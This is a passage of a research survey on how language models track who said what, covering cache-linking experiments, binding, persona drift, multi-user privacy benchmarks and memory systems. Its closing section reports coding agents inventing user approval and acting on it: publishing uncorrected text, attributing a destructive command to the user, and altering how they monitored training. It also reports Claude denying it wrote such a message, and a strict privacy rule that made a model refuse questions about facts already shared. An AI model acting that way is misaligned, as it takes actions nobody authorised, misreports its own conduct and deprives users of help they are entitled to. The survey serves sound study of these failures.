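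| | Theta's card | Lambda's card |
|---|---|---|
| Holder's own priority | Highest reliability | Fastest delivery |
| Robin's priority | Lowest emissions | Lowest emissions |
| Surcharge on Thursdays | Not mentioned | $6 |

Theta can learn the surcharge only from Lambda, so a correct answer from Theta shows that information has crossed the link. Robin's priority belongs to neither copy, so an answer that names it can't be mistaken for Theta's own priority or Lambda's. Theta's card has a line about office hours in place of Lambda's surcharge line, so the two cards are the same length.

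The procedure has three steps:

1. Lambda reads its card and chooses a delivery plan in a one-sentence note. Xu then saves Lambda's cache.
2. Theta reads its own card and writes its own note, without access to Lambda's cache.
3. Xu opens the link. Theta now reads both caches while it writes a short reflection and answers multiple-choice questions.

At each attention head, the link mixes what Theta would read from the two caches:

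o = o_own + β(o_par − o_own), where β = w · Z_par / (Z_own + w · Z_par)

Here o_own and o_par are the outputs the head would get from Theta's own cache and from its partner's. Z_own and Z_par are the total attention weights on each cache before the model scales them to add up to 1. The number w sets how much the partner's cache counts. At w = 1, the head attends to the two caches as if they were one long cache, and at w = 2 the partner's cache counts double.

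Xu ran 600 versions of the task, with different names, priorities and surcharges, on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. At equal weight, the receiving copy gave its partner's surcharge in every answer. But when asked which priority it had been assigned at the start, it gave its partner's priority in 49.3% of answers on Qwen and 49.1% on Llama. Xu calls this *misclaiming*, and it never happened without the link.

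The error rate is close to half because the receiver chose between the priorities without regard to whose they were. It tended to favor some priorities over others, whichever copy held them. Qwen, for instance, chose the competing priority over lowest cost in 78% to 90% of answers. Each priority belonged to the receiver as often as to the partner, so these choices were wrong about 50% of the time.

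The receiver also confused facts about Robin. In another set of 600 versions, the two cards gave Robin different priorities, and the receiver chose the one on its partner's card in 49.9% of answers in Qwen and 48.5% in Llama. "Self–other confusion", the term in Xu's title, is therefore accurate but narrow, because the receiver failed to keep the two cards apart and its own assignment was one of the facts affected.

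### What reduced the errors

Lambda's card names its holder as Lambda but then says "You were assigned", which might look like an instruction to any reader. So Xu rewrote the card to say that participant Lambda had the assignment. The table shows that the rewording made almost no difference, but sending Lambda's reflection as ordinary text nearly eliminated the errors.

| How the partner's information arrived | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
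|---|---|---|
| No link | 0% | 0% |
| Linked cache, equal weight | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Linked cache, double weight | 95.8% | 85.1% |
| Linked cache with third-person card, double weight | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| Text message signed with the partner's name | 0% | 0% |
| Unsigned text message | 14.6% | 0% |
| Cache moved in front, equal weight | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Cache moved in front, double weight | 36.3% | 72.4% |

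The last two rows test the effect of position. Both models encode a token's position by rotating its key through angles that grow with the position. A cache therefore records each token's position, but it has no separate entry for whose text the token came from. Lambda's name is in the cache only as part of the content.

In the original arrangement, Lambda's keys keep their old positions, so the line with Lambda's priority has the same positions as the line with Theta's. Some systems that share caches use this layout, while others place the incoming cache before the receiver's own text. Xu imitated the second layout by rotating Lambda's keys back until the whole cache ended just before Theta's first token, without changing the words or the stored values.

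Misclaiming almost disappeared in Qwen but hardly changed in Llama. To check that the rotation itself was not disturbing the models, Xu linked a copy of the receiver's own cache and moved it the same way. The receiver's answers about its own priority did not change, so the improvement must have come from the new position of the partner's information.

Shifting the cache by one or two positions changed misclaiming by less than half a percentage point on average, so exact alignment between the cards was not the cause. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that small changes in position barely affect binding. In Qwen, the errors declined gradually as the caches moved further apart. Xu could not tell whether this was because the caches overlapped less or because the partner's cache was further from the question.

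The binding experiments suggest another possible cause. The two copies read cards with the same layout, so they may have given their assignments the same tag. Together, Theta's and Lambda's caches would then contain two priorities that matched a question about Theta equally well. Xu did not examine the models' activations, so this is untested. Matching tags also could not explain the improvement in Qwen by themselves, because moving the cache changed only the rotation of the keys and would have left any tags in the stored values intact.

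### Fewer errors without better attribution

Qwen's lower error rate makes it seem that the model had learned which priority belonged to whom. If so, it should also have become better at identifying its partner's priority. In separate questions, Xu asked for the partner's priority and for the priority the receiver was currently using, which the receiver could legitimately have changed after reading its partner's card.

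| Answers at equal weight | Qwen, original position | Qwen, moved | Llama, original position | Llama, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's priority given as own assignment | 49.3% | 5.0% | 49.1% | 43.4% |
| Partner's priority given as the one in use | 48.4% | 6.5% | 49.5% | 5.8% |
| Partner's priority correctly given as the partner's | 17.3% | 12.8% | 41.0% | 31.5% |
| Robin's priority given as the partner's | 57.8% | 74.4% | 14.6% | 35.9% |
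| Own and partner's priorities both correct | 4.7% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 11.1% |

After the move, both models became worse at identifying their partner's priority. They more often named Robin's priority, which was also the most common guess without a link. The partner's priority had less influence on the answers in general, including those where it was correct. Even in Qwen, the receiver got both priorities right in only about one in nine cases.

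Llama also gave inconsistent answers after the move. It almost always named its own priority when asked which one it was using, but it still often named its partner's when asked which one it had been given. Asking only about the current priority would have missed most of the remaining confusion.

In another experiment, the two cards had conflicting surcharges. If moving the partner's cache simply made the receiver rely more on its own card, it should have affected the surcharge as much as the priority. In Qwen, misclaiming fell from 53.8% to 7.5%, but the share of answers with the partner's surcharge fell only from 50.4% to 42.2%. In Llama, both fell by about 7 percentage points. Position evidently affects some kinds of fact more than others, and Xu found no explanation for the difference.

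The models also could not reliably report the problem. Xu asked them whether another participant's memory had been inserted into their own. At double weight, Qwen answered yes 96.1% of the time with its partner's cache in the original position and 93.9% of the time with a copy of its own cache. With no link, it answered yes 1.1% of the time. Its answers reflected whether something had been added but barely distinguished its partner's cache from its own.

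These results come from two small models, one artificial task and a link that Xu built for the experiment. Ordinary chatbots don't read each other's caches. With a signed text message, the receiver never claimed the partner's priority as its own, and it correctly attributed that priority to the partner in 95.2% of answers with Qwen and 86.6% with Llama. Even an unsigned message rarely changed the original assignment the receiver reported, although it changed the priority the receiver reported using in about two-fifths of answers.

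The comparison does not show why text is safer. The message contained only Lambda's short reflection and came after Theta's card, whereas the cache contained Lambda's whole card and was placed over Theta's card or before it. Xu did not test a cache placed after Theta's card, which would have helped separate the effect of order from that of using text.

### How a model identifies its own turns

In ordinary conversation, words such as "I" and "you" also help show whom a fact is about. Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, tested how four models from 2024 interpret such words. In "Peter says that I am smart", "I" refers to the person reporting Peter's words, but in "Peter says, 'I am smart'", it refers to Peter. The researchers put such sentences into contexts that made either the right or the wrong reading seem more natural.

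Without quotation marks, the models averaged 99% on "I". With quotation marks, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored above 94%, but DeepSeek-V3 fell to 17% when the context favoured the wrong reading. All four models did worse on "you", and the context often affected their answers. For example, a description of Peter as arrogant might influence a model's answer about whom he was praising, although the grammar determines the correct answer.

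To use "I" correctly in its own reply, a model also has to identify which earlier turns were its own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the resulting activations in 25 open models. They used the ratio

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

D_US is the distance between the activations for the user and system versions of the text. D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the assistant version to the user and system versions. A low R_A means the assistant version stands apart from the other two. The researchers also calculated the corresponding ratios for the user and system versions. They counted a layer as marking the model's own messages if R_A was the lowest of the three ratios in at least 80% of test texts.

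Thirteen models had such a mark beyond the first third of their layers. This is consistent with Bogdan and Lindsey's finding of no fixed slot for characters described by the assistant, because a model can mark a whole message as its own without storing the traits in it separately. The mark identifies only the source of a message, so the model still has to determine who the message is about.

Seven of the thirteen models could also recognise their own messages when asked who wrote them, while none of the other twelve could. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for other messages.

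Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the seven models. In each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a message differed most. They replaced an assistant message's activations along those directions with the values from the user version. All six models then almost never attributed the message to themselves. The reverse edit made them more likely to attribute a user's message to themselves, though the size of the effect varied widely. Editing random directions had much less effect.

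The mark also influenced behaviour in a game. One message said that its writer had chosen a secret number. If the model had written the message, it should invite the user to guess, and otherwise it should guess the number itself. In the models that could play the game, editing the mark shifted their choice of role in the predicted direction, although nobody asked them who had written the message.

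The experiment shows how a model treats text under its own role marker, whether or not it generated that text. The mark can also depend on small formatting details. Qwen3.8-27B's chat template adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages. When the researchers removed this block and had the model answer without reasoning, the mark remained in only a few early layers, and the probability of "you" for the model's own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

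A model can recognise a turn as its own and still get wrong which identity "I" should refer to. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied this problem after Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else. The agent regularly received automated messages telling it to check for tasks. The software included Paul's description in the system prompt only on the first turn, but kept the full conversation history.

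Fraile Navarro recreated the two conditions. None of 20 sessions failed when the description was present on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it was present only on the first. In the failed sessions, the agent treated Paul as another party, failed to recognise that the user was addressing it, or added the standard reply to an automated check. The history alone could sometimes sustain the persona. Even without the description, the agent did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions when a conversation between Paul and a person replaced the automated messages. Because the automated messages also contained little about Paul, the experiment could not separate the effect of automation from that of content.

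Some failed agents returned to normal conversation after the user corrected them. Fraile Navarro then asked 18 of these agents who was speaking. Only one answered as Paul, and the rest identified themselves primarily as Claude. All 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul. These tests cover one model and one software setup, but they show that a normal-sounding reply is weak evidence about which identity a model attaches to "I".

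## Behavioural tests with several characters, speakers or users

Behavioural tests can use longer and more natural text than experiments on activations, and researchers can run them on models whose activations they can't inspect. The easiest tests involve a few objects in a short story, and the hardest involve group conversations millions of tokens long.

### Short stories with moving objects

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested people and models on the same kind of story. In each story, one character tidies a room and moves objects between a bag, a basket, a box and a drawer. For example, Lila puts a bookmark into the bag and then moves it to the drawer, and the reader has to say where the bookmark is. People read stories with up to three objects in three places, while models also got stories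 with four objects in four places.

The 48 participants had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer. When they had to name the place, their accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest. When they chose between two continuations, it fell from 89.0% to 76.0%. The number of things to track explained the decline, while how recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. These figures exclude participants who scored below 50% on a task, so the true human average is probably a little lower. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B scored close to 100% at every level.

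Drożdż and Heilbron tested smaller models by comparing the probabilities each model gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, reaching the human level at 410 million. Earlier studies with numbered boxes had found reliable tracking only in models with billions of parameters and extensive training on code.

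The result for small models is weaker than it looks, because a model could get several of the paper's examples right by favouring words it had already seen. In one, Dora puts a photo into the bag. The correct continuation has her take it out of the bag later, and the incorrect one has her take it out of the drawer, which the story never mentioned. The two large models did not depend on this preference, since they also did almost perfectly when they had to name the place.

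A model can also have the information without being able to state it when asked. Training the OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their accuracy at naming the place by up to 52.4 percentage points, but did not improve their accuracy at choosing between continuations, which fell from 88.5% to 78.0% in the smallest model.

Replacing the objects with invented words such as "kel", or with unlikely ones such as "happiness", changed accuracy by no more than 3 points, so the models were not just guessing from where things are usually found. But each story has only one character, so the test shows that models can link objects to places, and we can only infer that they can also link traits to people.

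### Two users with opposing traits

Al-Ratrout and colleagues tested that step directly with LOOKAWAY, the same 40 conversations they used to study whom a speaker is addressing. Each conversation is between two people, who have eight attributes each. Four of each person's attributes come up in the conversation, and the other four appear only in a written profile, which the agent may or may not receive. The two people are direct opposites in three ways, such as their taste for spicy food or their attitude to crowds, so an attribute given to the wrong person is easy to spot.

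A separate model, deepseek-r1:32b, listed the attributes stated in each reply. Human annotators agreed with 91.0% of its judgments in a small sample.

In 1,939 replies about the person speaking, neither qwen3.6 nor mistral-small3.2 gave the speaker an attribute of the other person. The only mix-ups came when one person asked about the other and mistral-small3.2 had both profiles; it attributed five facts to the wrong person, in four replies. Both models are small enough to run on a single graphics card, and the researchers had switched off their reasoning. Binding errors are evidently rare even in models this small when there are two people and clear labels.

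The replies had other problems in the 120 turns where one person asks about the other, as in "What does Robin like to do in her free time?"

| Model | Profiles it received | Gave an attribute of the right person | Gave only attributes of the asker | Revealed an attribute from outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.6 | None | 12.6% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| qwen3.6 | Asker's | 14.5% | 29.8% | 3.3% |
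| qwen3.6 | Both | 56.2% | 6.5% | 45.3% |
| mistral-small3.2 | None | 11.5% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| mistral-small3.2 | Asker's | 14.0% | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| mistral-small3.2 | Both | 39.1% | 8.6% | 25.9% |

When the models were asked about someone else but had only the asker's profile, nearly 30% of their replies mentioned the asker's traits and none of the other person's. The researchers don't count this as a mix-up, because the models didn't attribute the traits to the other person. Most of these replies disappeared once the models also had the other person's profile.

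Adding the second profile caused leaks. With both profiles, 45.3% of qwen3.6's replies revealed something the other person had not shared. For example, when Xenia asked how Astrid liked to spend time, the model answered that Astrid works long hours on a farm and watches television. Both facts were true of Astrid, but she had mentioned neither. As in the workplace chats of *MuPPET*, this was a leak and not a binding error. Without any profile, the rates were 5.4% and 3.9%, from guesses that happened to be right.

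The prompts had not said that the profiles were private, so Al-Ratrout and colleagues repeated the test on qwen3.6 with two versions of a privacy rule:

| Instruction | Revealed an unshared attribute when asked about one | Answered questions about attributes already shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Use only what the person has said aloud | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Profiles are confidential, so say you don't know | 8.8% | 20.5% |

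To follow the milder rule, the model has to track which of her own attributes Astrid has mentioned in the conversation. The model broke this rule in about a quarter of cases, even though it never confused Astrid with Xenia. The stricter rule prevented most disclosures, but it also made the model refuse questions whose answers everyone present had already heard.

### Telling voices apart

LOOKAWAY labels each line with the speaker's name when the model has a profile, but a voice assistant usually has to work out who is speaking from the sound. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech models with short dialogues in English and Chinese. In each dialogue, someone tells the assistant a secret, and later either the same person or a different one asks about it.

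The test has three levels. At the first, the speaker tells the assistant not to share the secret with anyone. At the second, the speaker asks the assistant to keep it "between us", so the assistant should tell only the original speaker. At the third, the speaker gives no instruction, and the assistant has to judge from the content that the information is private. At the second and third levels, a model that always refused or always answered would be right about half the time.

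The researchers also ran a control in which one speaker states a harmless fact and another asks about it. The table gives the English results for this control and for the second and third levels.

| Model | Harmless fact | Secret, with instruction | Secret, without instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 66.1% | 55.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 97.4% | 49.9% | 48.4% |
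| Kimi-Audio | 91.9% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 89.8% | 48.3% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reading text with speaker labels | 99.3% | 88.4% | 85.2% |

As in LOOKAWAY, the models appear to follow a conversation between two people but don't protect what one of them has said. The control doesn't quite support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models have no basic difficulty with conversations between several speakers. A model can score high on the control even if it treats both speakers as one, because it can repeat a harmless fact to whoever asks without detecting that the voice has changed.

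Gemini 2.0 Flash was 22 percentage points more accurate on secrets with an instruction when it was given the dialogues as text with speaker labels than when it was given them as audio. At the level that relies most on common sense, it scored 85.2% with labelled text and 55.5% with audio. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from processing the audio, including recognising who is speaking, although the paper describes world knowledge and common sense, rather than voice processing, as the ultimate barrier.

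Another test used dialogues in which the speaker changed in half of the cases. If the change made no difference, half of the errors should have come from those cases. They accounted for between 58.7% and 60.6% of the errors for three open models, and 50.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The open models therefore made somewhat more errors when the speaker changed.

Training Kimi-Audio on a large set of similar dialogues raised its accuracy on English secrets with an instruction from 49.6% to 83.9%. The trained model's accuracy fell to 77.5% when the second speaker's voice resembled the first speaker's. The models ranked in much the same order on recordings by 18 volunteers as on synthetic voices. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

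### A separate memory for each user

Software that can recognise the speaker can keep people's information apart before the language model sees any of it. *AFA* (Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) does this for several people who share one voice assistant. It compares the voice with stored samples to identify the user, then gives the language model only that user's profile and past conversations.

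To test the system, the researchers formed 15 pairs of invented users with different profiles. The two users in a pair took turns asking questions, ten each, which produced 300 replies from GPT-4o. The researchers then measured *persona attribution accuracy*, which is based on how closely a reply resembles each user's profile:

lift(y, p) = sim(y, p) − sim(y_ref, p)

Here y is the reply, p is a profile, and y_ref is a reference answer to the same question. The function sim measures how similar two texts are by comparing vectors that a small language model computes for them. A reply counts as correctly attributed if its lift is higher for the right user's profile than for the other user's. The reference answer corrects for the topic, because any answer about cooking will resemble the profile of someone who cooks.

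| Setting | Persona attribution accuracy |
|---|---|
| One shared history, no profiles | 35.7% |
| Separate memories, fixed profiles | 60.3% |
| Separate memories, profiles updated after each turn | 61.3% |

The increase of about 25 points shows that GPT-4o gives more fitting answers when it receives the right person's information. It does not measure binding alone, because in the first setting nobody told the model who was speaking, and both users' questions formed a single history. GPT-4o could only guess from the content which earlier questions belonged to the current speaker. A test of binding would have given it both profiles and both histories with names attached, much as LOOKAWAY did.

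The first setting also lacked profiles, and profiles may matter more than keeping memories separate. When the system started with no profiles and had to build them from the conversation, accuracy reached only 41% after 20 turns. The paper attributes nearly all of the gain to recognising the user, but this result suggests that most of it came from the profiles written in advance.

The measure can also count a bland reply as misattributed, because the reference answers already resemble the right user's profile. They come from a dataset in which the model that wrote each answer was given that profile. Suppose a reference answer has a similarity of 0.50 to the right profile and 0.30 to the wrong one, while a bland reply that contains nothing about either person has a similarity of 0.35 to both. The bland reply then has a lift of −0.15 for the right user and +0.05 for the wrong one, so it counts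 as misattributed.

This could explain why the first setting scored below 50%, which Al-Ratrout and colleagues interpret as a drift towards the wrong user. Some replies did mix the users up. A rock fan who asked about clothes was offered "pastel hair colors and floral-inspired makeup", which came from the other user's earlier conversation about dyeing hair for Easter. But we can't conclude that 64% of the replies contained such a mistake, since many may have been generic.

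Two human raters, who did not know which setting each reply came from, rated the replies' personalisation at an average of 2.32 out of 5 with the shared history and 3.70 with separate, updated memories. The raters thus confirmed that the replies became more personal, but they did not count mix-ups.

Keeping separate memories also relies on recognising each speaker's voice. AFA identified the speaker correctly in all 50 test recordings, but these came from only five synthetic voices. In VoxPrivacy, similar voices reduced accuracy more than the other two kinds of attack tested. If a system like AFA mistook one resident for another, it would give the model the wrong person's entire history, and the model would have no way to detect the error.

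### Workplace conversations with millions of tokens

A busy group chat eventually becomes too long for a model to read in full for every question. Developers therefore add a *memory system*, which stores information from the conversation and retrieves a small part of it for each question. The model can then attribute a fact correctly only if the system has stored and retrieved the information needed.

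*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model systems on invented workplace conversations from technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance, averaging 2.7 million tokens in length. Each question comes from a particular member of the group, because the right answer can depend on who is asking. For instance, "token" means a unit of text to someone who works on language models and a login credential to someone who designs computer systems.

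The table shows the accuracy of seven methods when GPT-5 writes the answers. The first two search the original messages, and the other five are memory systems that process the messages in advance. BM25 is a keyword search that ranks messages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search ranks messages by how similar their meaning is to the question's.

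| Method | Questions about "me" or "my" | Terms that depend on the speaker's role | Decisions that changed | Average of all six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.8% | 14.2% | 25.2% | 43.2% |
| Embedding search | 46.9% | 21.7% | 23.4% | 38.0% |
| Mem0 | 20.4% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 25.7% |
| MemGPT | 28.6% | 20.8% | 17.8% | 28.2% |
| A-Mem | 46.9% | 26.4% | 22.4% | 35.1% |
| HippoRAG | 42.9% | 30.2% | 27.1% | 39.7% |
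| Hindsight | 40.8% | 37.7% | 17.8% | 46.0% |

The best memory system, Hindsight, averaged 46.0%. Keyword search beat the other four memory systems, even though it only indexes the words of the messages in advance. On questions about "me" or "my", which require the system to know who is asking, no memory system did better than embedding search. Questions with no answer in the conversation raised the averages, because most methods scored above 75% on them by declining to answer.

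The researchers kept only questions that a baseline agent with access to conversation search had failed to answer. If the agent answered a draft question correctly, they made it harder and tried again. An accuracy of 46.0% on such questions therefore doesn't mean that a system would be wrong more than half the time in an ordinary office. The comparison between methods is more reliable. The selection should, if anything, have put search methods at a disadvantage, which makes the result for BM25 more striking.

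Most of the errors also came from failed retrieval, so they reveal little about how the language model binds facts to people. Depending on the method, the system failed to retrieve the necessary message for 41% to 79% of the questions. It retrieved the message but still answered incorrectly for only 7% to 24%. Yang and colleagues argue that memory systems lose the structure of a group conversation when they turn messages into separate facts. A stored fact such as "the deadline is Friday" is of little use if two project managers gave different deadlines and the system did not record who gave which.

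Questions about terms that depend on the speaker's role were the exception. Almost every method answered fewer than 40% of them correctly, even when it had found the relevant message. To answer them, the model has to work out what the asker means by a word and match it with the different word a colleague used for the same thing.

### Storing the source and the subject

*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) tests models' memory in groups of friends, relatives, neighbours and people with a shared hobby. Such groups lack the job titles that, in an office, give some indication of who is likely to have said what. The benchmark has 1,031 questions about 43 invented groups of 4 to 30 members. A typical question is which member of a photography group believes that the value of a session lies in intention, not in the number of pictures. Two members could plausibly have said this, so the model has to track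 which one did.

When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, four memory systems scored between 0.12 and 0.18 out of 1. Searching the original messages raised the score to 0.346, and giving the model the whole conversation raised it to 0.370. The conversations do contain the answers, since another model that checked the questions averaged 0.95 from the text alone. Owolabi had excluded groups on which this checker scored below 0.70, which inflates its average somewhat, but GPT-4o-mini still clearly missed a lot of the information in the conversations.

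Many memory systems were designed for one user, so they file a statement under the person who made it. If Marcus says that his brother is allergic to shellfish, such a system stores the allergy under Marcus. This binding error occurs before the language model gets a question about allergies. A later search for Marcus's allergies finds one he doesn't have, and a search for his brother's may find nothing.

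Owolabi built a variant called Subject-Mem that files each fact under the person it concerns. It scored 0.78 on attribution questions, compared with 0.25 to 0.46 without this change. A second variant records who disagreed with a group decision, because other systems tend to replace individual objections with the consensus. It scored 0.70 on questions about group decisions. Each variant addresses one kind of failure, and three other kinds in the benchmark remain unsolved.

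To answer questions about who reported a fact, a system must store the fact's source as well as its subject. SpeakerMem-R1, the system by Zheng and colleagues, has separate fields for the two and can handle questions about either. To answer what Alice thinks of Bob, it looks for records with Alice as the source and Bob as the subject. It also keeps every original message with the speaker's name, and uses a person's messages if it has no record for that person.

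Zheng and colleagues ran SocialMemBench with two newer models. The table gives the share of correct answers to its questions about who said something.

| What the answering model received | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from Mem0 | 11.3% | 17.5% |
| Results of embedding search | 62.5% | 66.2% |
| Results of BM25 | 66.2% | 75.0% |
| Facts from HippoRAG | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| Facts from A-Mem | 80.0% | 70.0% |
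| The whole conversation | 73.8% | 82.5% |
| Records and messages from SpeakerMem-R1 | 80.0% | 83.8% |

A simpler version of SpeakerMem-R1, which does not run a second search when the first finds too little, reached 90.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 16 points higher than giving the model the whole conversation. With GPT-5.6-luna, the full system scored 83.8%, compared with 82.5% for the whole conversation. That is a difference of one answer if the test had 80 questions, as the percentages suggest. GPT-5.6-luna seems able to do most of the sorting itself when the conversation is short enough to read in full.

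On GroupMemBench, whether SpeakerMem-R1 beat BM25 depended on the language model. SpeakerMem-R1 scored 47.9% against BM25's 44.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 42.7% against 46.2% with GPT-5.6-luna.

It is hard to say how much of the success comes from storing the source and subject separately, because Zheng and colleagues did not test a version that kept everything else but had only one field for a person. Removing all the structured records lowered overall accuracy on SocialMemBench from 69.2% to 54.8%, while removing the original messages lowered it to 42.6%, so the exact wording contributed more to accuracy than the records did. Subject-Mem offers more direct evidence that it matters whose name a system files a fact under.

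The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write the records. Part of its reward depended on how well its records matched a reference set for each person:

Φ = 0.8 · (average of F_p over all p) + 0.2 · (lowest F_p)

F_p is the quality of the match for person p, and the group as a whole counts as one more "person". A record with the right content but the wrong source or subject earned nothing. The second term kept the model from scoring well by recording the most talkative members accurately while neglecting someone who spoke little. This stage of training raised accuracy from 57.4% to 68.2% on 305 questions about groups the model had not seen in training. Accuracy was 71.5% when the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the records.

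When a question asked for each member's position on an issue, no method got more than 18.2% of the answers right, even with the whole conversation. An answer presumably counts as wrong if it is wrong about any one member. If errors are independent, a model that is right about each person 80% of the time would be right about all the members of a group of five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A model could therefore score low on these questions and still attribute individual statements fairly well.

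### People who share a name

In most of these tests, a person's name is the main clue to who they are, so people with the same name should be harder to keep apart. Memory systems can make the problem worse. Graphiti, one of the four systems Owolabi tested, combines entities with the same name into a single entry. If a group had two members called Alex, Graphiti might store both people's facts in one place, and the language model would receive them already merged. The opposite problem arises when one person goes by several names. Zheng and colleagues list these aliases among the difficulties SpeakerMem-R1 does not solve.

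An August 2026 benchmark of historical figures tested namesakes directly, using five cases. Every model scored 0 out of 5 when given only the names, and adding context resolved most of the cases. Five cases are too few to show much about how often models confuse namesakes in general. The benefit of context is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, in which the model distinguished the two Carols by country.

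A score of zero when the question gives only a name is also not clearly a binding error. If the name fits two people, the model has no basis for choosing between them, and the best response may be to ask which one the user means. Systems in everyday use have also confused namesakes.

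## Failures reported from systems in use

A complaint about a deployed system can establish that the system made a particular mistake and what the consequences were. It is weak evidence of how often the mistake happens, because people rarely report sessions that went well. It also seldom reveals the cause, because users see only the finished product, which combines a language model with software that assembles its input and often with a search engine or stored memory.

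### Coding agents that answer their own questions

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which lets Claude edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes two incidents from January. In one, Dwyer asked for a preview of an article and a list of its five worst typos or errors. Claude found five, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the errors uncorrected. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the errors and published the article again.

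In the other incident, Claude failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer. It wrote that the results were enough and that "I" would check the missing routes manually, which makes sense only if "I" is Dwyer.

Dwyer had switched off the prompts that ask a user to approve each action, and some readers blamed the first incident on that. Dwyer's April follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), argues that permission settings limit the damage a false instruction can do but don't explain why Claude attributed the instruction to the user.

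The follow-up adds two cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive AI processor) and then claimed that the user had given that instruction. In the other, Claude wrote "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

Young reported on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code behaved similarly while monitoring the training of other models. Between checks, it sometimes sent itself a message beginning with "Human:". Some of these messages contained instructions to change how it monitored the training, and it followed them. This happened with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

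Another LessWrong user described a message that approved saving changes to a project. The user interrupted and objected that they had never typed it. Claude agreed that the message wasn't the user's and said it had made no changes. But Claude had answered Dwyer's question with a flat denial, so its account of who wrote a message is not reliable evidence either way.

One commenter worried that invented messages could let a model avoid a conflict between obeying the user and taking a shortcut, for example by having an imaginary user allow it to skip a test. This is speculation, but it fits both of Dwyer's incidents, in which the invented message excused Claude from further work. Two incidents are too few to tell whether that was a coincidence.

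The reports don't show how often the problem occurs. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not again for months, and suspects that people notice it only when Claude gives itself permission to do something harmful. If so, harmless cases would go unreported. The April article reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and readers added more examples. These show that the problem affects more than one user, but ten examples could come from a thousand sessions or a hundred million.

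### The model or the surrounding software

Dwyer blames the *harness*, the software that assembles each request to the model and carries out the model's commands. On this view, the harness labels some of Claude's internal messages as the user's, which is why Claude so confidently attributes them to the user. Claude would then have read its input correctly, and the harness would have caused the mistake about who wrote the messages.

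The rival explanation is that the model itself makes the mistake. A language model can write either side of a conversation. Normally it ends its turn with a special marker, and the software then stops it and waits for the user. If the model continues instead, it may write the user's reply as part of its own turn. Even if the harness correctly labels all of this text as the assistant's, the model could mistake some of it for the user's when it rereads the conversation. That would be an ownership error like those in the laboratory experiments.

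Claude's confidence does not help decide between these explanations, because a model that had misread its own turn could be just as confident. Dwyer notes in an update to the April article that people have reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, which is evidence against a bug found only in Claude Code. Dwyer adds that the problem seems to occur more often when a conversation approaches the maximum length the model can process. This fits either explanation, since a model could confuse the speakers in a long text, and software that shortens long conversations could mislabel what remains.

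A failure in Cursor, a code editor with its own AI agent, has a clearer explanation because the company responded. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), a user called RYSH233 describes a session with Claude Opus 4.7 in which the agent offered several options. A message in Chinese meaning "I choose B" then appeared, with a date and the tags that Cursor puts around a user's request. RYSH233 had not sent it, but the agent responded as if it were real.

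Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs:

- The editor sometimes told the model that its last response had been interrupted and that it should continue, even when the response was complete.
- The model sometimes reproduced the tags around users' messages, which made its own text look like a message from the user.

Together the bugs created a loop of long, expensive requests that used up part of RYSH233's monthly allowance. Cursor paid about $30 in compensation, but RYSH233 had lost confidence in the agent and stopped using the editor. The staff later said newer versions had made the false interruptions much less common, but that they were still working on the imitation user messages.

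In this case, both the software and the model contributed to the failure. The same may not be true of Claude Code, which has a different harness. But Opus 4.7 wrote imitation user messages in both products, so the model is probably part of the cause in Claude Code too.

*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) cites a bug report with a different trigger. When someone cancelled part of a batch of commands, the model invented the missing output and an instruction from the user. It may have been filling a gap where text from someone else would normally appear.

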